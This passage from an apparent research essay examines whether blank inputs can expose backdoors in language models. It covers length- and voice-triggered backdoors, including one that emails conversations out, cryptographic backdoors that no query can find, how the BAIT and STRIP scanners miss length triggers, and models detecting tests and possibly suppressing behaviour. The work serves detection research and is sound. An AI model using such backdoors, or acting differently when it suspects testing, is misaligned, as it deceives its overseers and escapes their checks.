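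Even a model's response to a truly empty prompt can change over time. *Prompting the Unknown* (2024) reports that in late 2023, GPT-4-0613 responded to one with passages about travel to Mars and about police officers covering for each other. The same named version later behaved differently, possibly because OpenAI had adjusted it.

An input's length is also information. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to tell inputs of at least 90 tokens from inputs of at most 65. The classifier did this easily in the early layers, even for a version of the model without a backdoor. Its AUC was still 0.90 in layer 34, close to the output. Blank inputs of different lengths are therefore different inputs to the model.

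Using several blank inputs that a model interprets differently makes it easier to distinguish a disposition from a quirk of interpretation. If a behaviour appears after an empty message, a run of random words and an unfinished document, it is less likely to result from how the model interprets any one of them. Using several blanks would not help when the task is to compare two texts, because identical blanks tend to look like a match.

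### Whether a blank looks like a test

A model that interprets a blank input as a test might behave differently than it does with users. For one of the garbled strings, Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its reasoning that the user was probably testing how it handled gibberish, had pasted corrupted text or was trying to disguise a message. It later decided not to mention a possible test in its answer, but it reached the limit of about 20,000 tokens before answering.

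Models often give no sign of such a suspicion. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well models can distinguish tests from real use, treats what they say about being tested as a lower bound on what they recognise. It cites earlier work in which models that do not reason before answering mentioned a test less than 1% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear classifier on activations could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. The information is therefore present in the model, but the model may not use it.

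Artificial-looking text seems to be one of the main clues that models use to identify tests, at least for small models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and invented-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given. The share fell to about 60% in models near 12 billion parameters, whose explanations more often cited a known benchmark or the purpose of the question. Rewriting the prompts to remove test-like phrases changed the models' classification from "test" to "real use" 48% of the time on average.

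The prompts came from existing datasets and were not blank, so the results are only indirect evidence about blank inputs. The models were also asked directly about tests, so their answers may not reflect their reasoning when unprompted. Among blank inputs, an empty message probably looks least like a test, because real users sometimes press "send" too early. Random Unicode is harder to explain as normal use. A random prefill also inserts text into the model's own turn, which some models can detect.

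When a model classifies an input as a test, the effect on a probe depends on the disposition the probe targets. A backdoor triggered by a fixed string should work regardless of that classification. A model with a hidden objective might suppress the related behaviour on any input it classifies as a test. If it classified 90% of random strings as tests and suppressed the behaviour on all of them, the investigator would see the behaviour at a tenth of its usual rate.

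### Two models that agree on every blank

Even if a blank input were perfectly neutral, it could miss a behaviour that depends on a condition. Take a clean model and a backdoored one that behave identically whenever the trigger is absent. If $B$ is a set of blank inputs and none of them contains the trigger, then

$$p_{\text{clean}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{backdoored}}(y \mid x) \qquad \text{for every } x \in B$$

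The two models give the same distribution of replies to inputs from $B$, so a test that uses only those inputs must flag both models equally often. Its detection rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate. This holds even if the tester sends more inputs, chooses each one based on earlier replies, or reads exact probabilities.

Fine-tuned models rarely agree this closely. Suppose instead that the two models' replies to each blank differ by a total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon$. Then the detection rate of a test that uses $n$ replies can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most $n\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the difference after 10,000 replies is at most one percentage point. This limit applies to tests that use only the text of the replies. Someone who could compare the model's probabilities with a reference model's might notice the difference immediately.

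An investigator could try to include the trigger in $B$ by chance, but the odds depend enormously on how precise the trigger is. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are

$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}$$

strings of five tokens. Testing a million of them per second would take about a billion years.

Now suppose that any one of the trigger's five tokens activates the backdoor half the time, much as single tokens did in the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. The chance that a single random token activates it is

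$$\frac{5}{32{,}000} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{12{,}800}$$

so about 38,000 random tokens would give a 95% chance of at least one success. If the backdoor needed two particular tokens in a row, the odds would drop to about one in a billion. Random search is thus practical against very fuzzy triggers and hopeless against slightly more exact ones.

### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found by querying

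Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some backdoors no efficient search can do better than random guessing. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell applicants a small change to their forms, such as a few different digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

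The construction uses a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. The secret key produces a signature for any message, and the public key checks whether a signature is valid. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature for a new message is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many signed messages.

The company treats each input as a message $m$ and a possible signature $z$. If $h$ is the honest classifier, the backdoored one is

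$$\tilde{h}(m, z) = \begin{cases} \text{the company's choice} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ h(m, z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The company activates the backdoor by replacing $z$ with a valid signature. In the loan example, the signature would go into the least important digits on the form.

The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that an efficient test can distinguish $\tilde{h}$ from $h$ by sending inputs and reading outputs.
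2. The two classifiers differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so the test must at some point send one of these.
3. The test does not have the secret key, so it has forged a signature.
4. This contradicts the security of the signature scheme, so no such test exists.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that the tester has realistic computing power. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them, and they are enough to build digital signatures. The proof has to limit the tester's computing power because a tester who could try every input would eventually find a valid signature.

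The proof also covers blank inputs, so they cannot reveal such a backdoor either. This is still true if the model outputs probabilities, because the added check leaves those unchanged too.

### What the proof leaves open

With access to the weights, someone might find the signature check and conclude that the network contains a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide the check. Finding an input that activates the backdoor would still be infeasible.

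They also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from someone who has all the weights and the training data. These results cover only two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random features. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but tampers with the random numbers that set up this layer. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices, or about finding sparse patterns in noisy data, are hard. The attacker activates these backdoors by adding the same secret vector to any input, so anyone who obtains one altered input and its original can work out the vector and use it on other inputs. The signature version does not have this weakness.

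Goldwasser and colleagues defined all this for classifiers. The signature argument does not depend on what the model outputs, so it should also apply to a language model that checks for a signature somewhere in its prompt processing. The results on hidden layers are harder to extend, since large language models have many layers and training changes all of them. The 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor in the initial random numbers could survive that training.

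It also matters how an attacker would get a signature check into a language model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that poisoned training data cannot do it. The proof is short. Suppose that an attacker labels $m$ training examples according to a secret rule $V$, where $V(x) = 1$ means that $x$ is a trigger, and that ordinary training on these examples installs the backdoor. A defender who has $m$ labelled examples of their own can run the same training and check when the resulting model misbehaves. This gives them a copy of the rule with an error rate of at most

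$$\max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ is how often the backdoor fails on triggers and $\varepsilon_0$ is how often it activates on other inputs. A rule that training can install is therefore one that a defender can learn. No efficient learner can pick up a secure signature check from examples, so training on examples cannot install it.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the key made the rule a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

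This means that someone who only contributes training data could not carry out the worst-case attack, but someone who distributes a finished model could, by writing the check directly into its weights. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that does this.

The result is less useful to someone who has only blank inputs. The defender in the proof has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including triggers. Blank inputs provide no triggers, and obtaining them is usually the hard part. Kaneko's result also concerns reconstructing the rule, which is a different task from detecting whether a model has a backdoor.

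### Input length as a trigger

Wen and colleagues trained backdoors that are triggered by the number of tokens in the input rather than by particular words. They tried a threshold (at least $\tau$ tokens), a band (between $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$) and an exact length. All three types worked at least 96% of the time in four open models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters, and 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%.

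These backdoors can activate without an attacker present. In one test, the model was meant to email the conversation to an outside address once it became long enough. The model did so correctly in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and in 75% of those with at least 700, though the longer group had only 32 conversations. A single-turn test with short inputs would not reach that length.

Most blank inputs are short, so they don't trigger harmful behaviour that starts only above a certain length. The right probe for this varies the input's length while keeping its content the same. An investigator could send neutral text of 10, 20, 40 and 80 tokens, keep doubling the length, and look for a sudden change in behaviour. Reaching 40,000 tokens takes only 13 inputs. Finding a trigger that responds to one exact length would require testing nearly every length, but 40,000 inputs is still very few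 compared with $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ strings.

The extra tokens count only if the model attends to them. Wen and colleagues added 50 padding tokens to a 50-token input but set the model to ignore them, and a backdoor with a 90-token threshold activated no more often than before. They then kept short inputs unchanged and altered only the position numbers given to the model. Adding 80 to every position had no effect, but tripling the distances between positions made the backdoor activate every time, so it was responding to the apparent distance between tokens.

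A single repeated word is the simplest constant input, but it may be a poor choice because long repetitions disturb a model in other ways. Wen and colleagues suggest using texts with similar meanings and controlled lengths. Comparing the results with those of a reference model would also help, since any model may behave somewhat differently on long inputs.

Existing detectors can miss these backdoors if nobody varies the input length. BAIT, a scanner that reconstructs a backdoor's fixed reply, found none of them. STRIP mixes each input with other texts and checks whether the output becomes suspiciously predictable. It worked on inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, because about 60 tokens of added text pushed them well over the 90-token threshold. On inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the backdoored model looked almost the same as the clean one.

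The boundary of a length trigger is blurred, so an investigator could skip some lengths and still see an effect. A backdoor designed to reveal the system prompt at 64 tokens did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens and reached 100% only at 67. Wen and colleagues sharpened the boundary by adding harmless training examples close to the trigger length, but this also made the backdoor less reliable.

### A voice as a trigger

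Speech models can respond to who is speaking. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech models to write "I am hacked" whenever the actor Judi Dench spoke. The fine-tuning used two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of cloned speech, and the tests used real recordings from other sessions.

| Model | Success on Dench's voice | False alarms, other celebrities | False alarms, FLEURS recordings |
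|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 19.5% |

A silent recording cannot activate this backdoor because it contains no voice. Transcripts do not help either, because the trigger is the sound of the voice, whatever sentence is spoken. The equivalent of a constant input would be one fixed sentence read by many different people. This would activate the backdoor only if the readers included the target or someone with a very similar voice, so a tester would have to guess whom an attacker might want to target.

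The two Qwen models are much easier to detect than the Parakeet model, which testing on strangers' voices would be unlikely to expose. At a false-alarm rate of 26.1%, testing ten recordings from FLEURS, a collection of ordinary speech, would give a 95% chance of seeing the malicious output at least once. But the 3B model's rate varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.4 points, so some versions probably produced it far less often.

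### What a sample can rule out

Samples can show that a behaviour is rare, but not that it is absent. If a behaviour appears with probability $p$ in each reply, the chance of missing it in $n$ independent replies is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Replies without the behaviour | Highest rate still plausible |
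|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 512 | 0.58% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

The first row applies to the 24 calls in which Claude Opus 5, with the longer system prompt, never wrote a document. The true rate of writing one could still be more than one in ten.

A single hit gives only a rough estimate of how often a model produces related text. Haselhorst and colleagues found one related text among 512 samples from their Harry Potter model, which suggests a rate of 0.2%. The exact 95% interval runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%, a more than 200-fold range. The hit does prove that the model can produce such a text.

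These limits apply only if the replies are independent, and at a temperature of zero, a thousand replies to the same prompt are normally one reply repeated. With a top-p setting of 0.9, a behaviour that starts with an unlikely token may never appear, however large the sample. If a reviewer or an automated judge notices only a share $s$ of the cases, the limit becomes about $3/(ns)$, so it doubles when half of the cases go unnoticed.

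The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. If a share $w_k$ of all real prompts is of type $k$ and the behaviour appears in a share $p_k$ of the replies to that type, its overall rate is

$$p = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Blank prompts measure one $p_k$, usually for a type with a tiny $w_k$. Ten million clean replies to an empty message would give no information about the other terms. Eshra and colleagues similarly warn against treating estimates from random strings as the rate in real use. Their estimates changed substantially when they generated the strings from a different model's vocabulary.

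They also developed a way to measure rates far below $3/n$, for behaviours that come in degrees. To estimate how often random strings cause extremely long replies, they keep the strings with the longest replies, generate variations of them, keep the longest again and continue until they reach the target length. If each round keeps a fraction $p_0$, and $n_F$ of the $N$ strings in the last round reach the target after $m - 1$ rounds of selection, the estimate is

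$$\hat{p} = p_0^{\,m-1}\,\frac{n_F}{N}$$

For example, three rounds that each keep the top 10%, followed by a final round in which 20% reach the target, give an estimate of $0.1^3 \times 0.2$, or 1 in 5,000. In some cases, as few as 200 replies were enough. But the search depends on near misses, such as replies that are somewhat too long, and a well-hidden backdoor gives no partial response before the trigger is complete.

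### Why many real backdoors are easier to find

Attackers often fail to meet the conditions that make detection impossible. Fine-tuning usually changes how a model responds to unrelated text, so the clean and backdoored models respond differently to some content-free inputs. Without the trigger, the DEPLOYMENT model that Goodfire tested gave its malicious reply about once in 5,000 samples. At that rate, about 15,000 samples would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which is far more practical than guessing a five-token trigger. Comparing the model's logits with those of a reference model can take much less work.

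Better concealment often makes a backdoor less reliable. Sharpening the length trigger had this effect, and the penalty that hid the Harry Potter backdoor from activation comparisons also made it fail half the time. An attacker who needs a backdoor to work on the first attempt may have to accept some leakage.

Hiding a backdoor does not always require so large a trade-off, however. The triggers in Khilar's penalised models were hidden from a weight-based search with no loss of accuracy, and a signature check does not change the model's behaviour on other inputs. Researchers also built most of the backdoors in these experiments without trying to hide them from the test in question, so the high detection rates are good evidence about careless attackers but much weaker evidence about careful ones.
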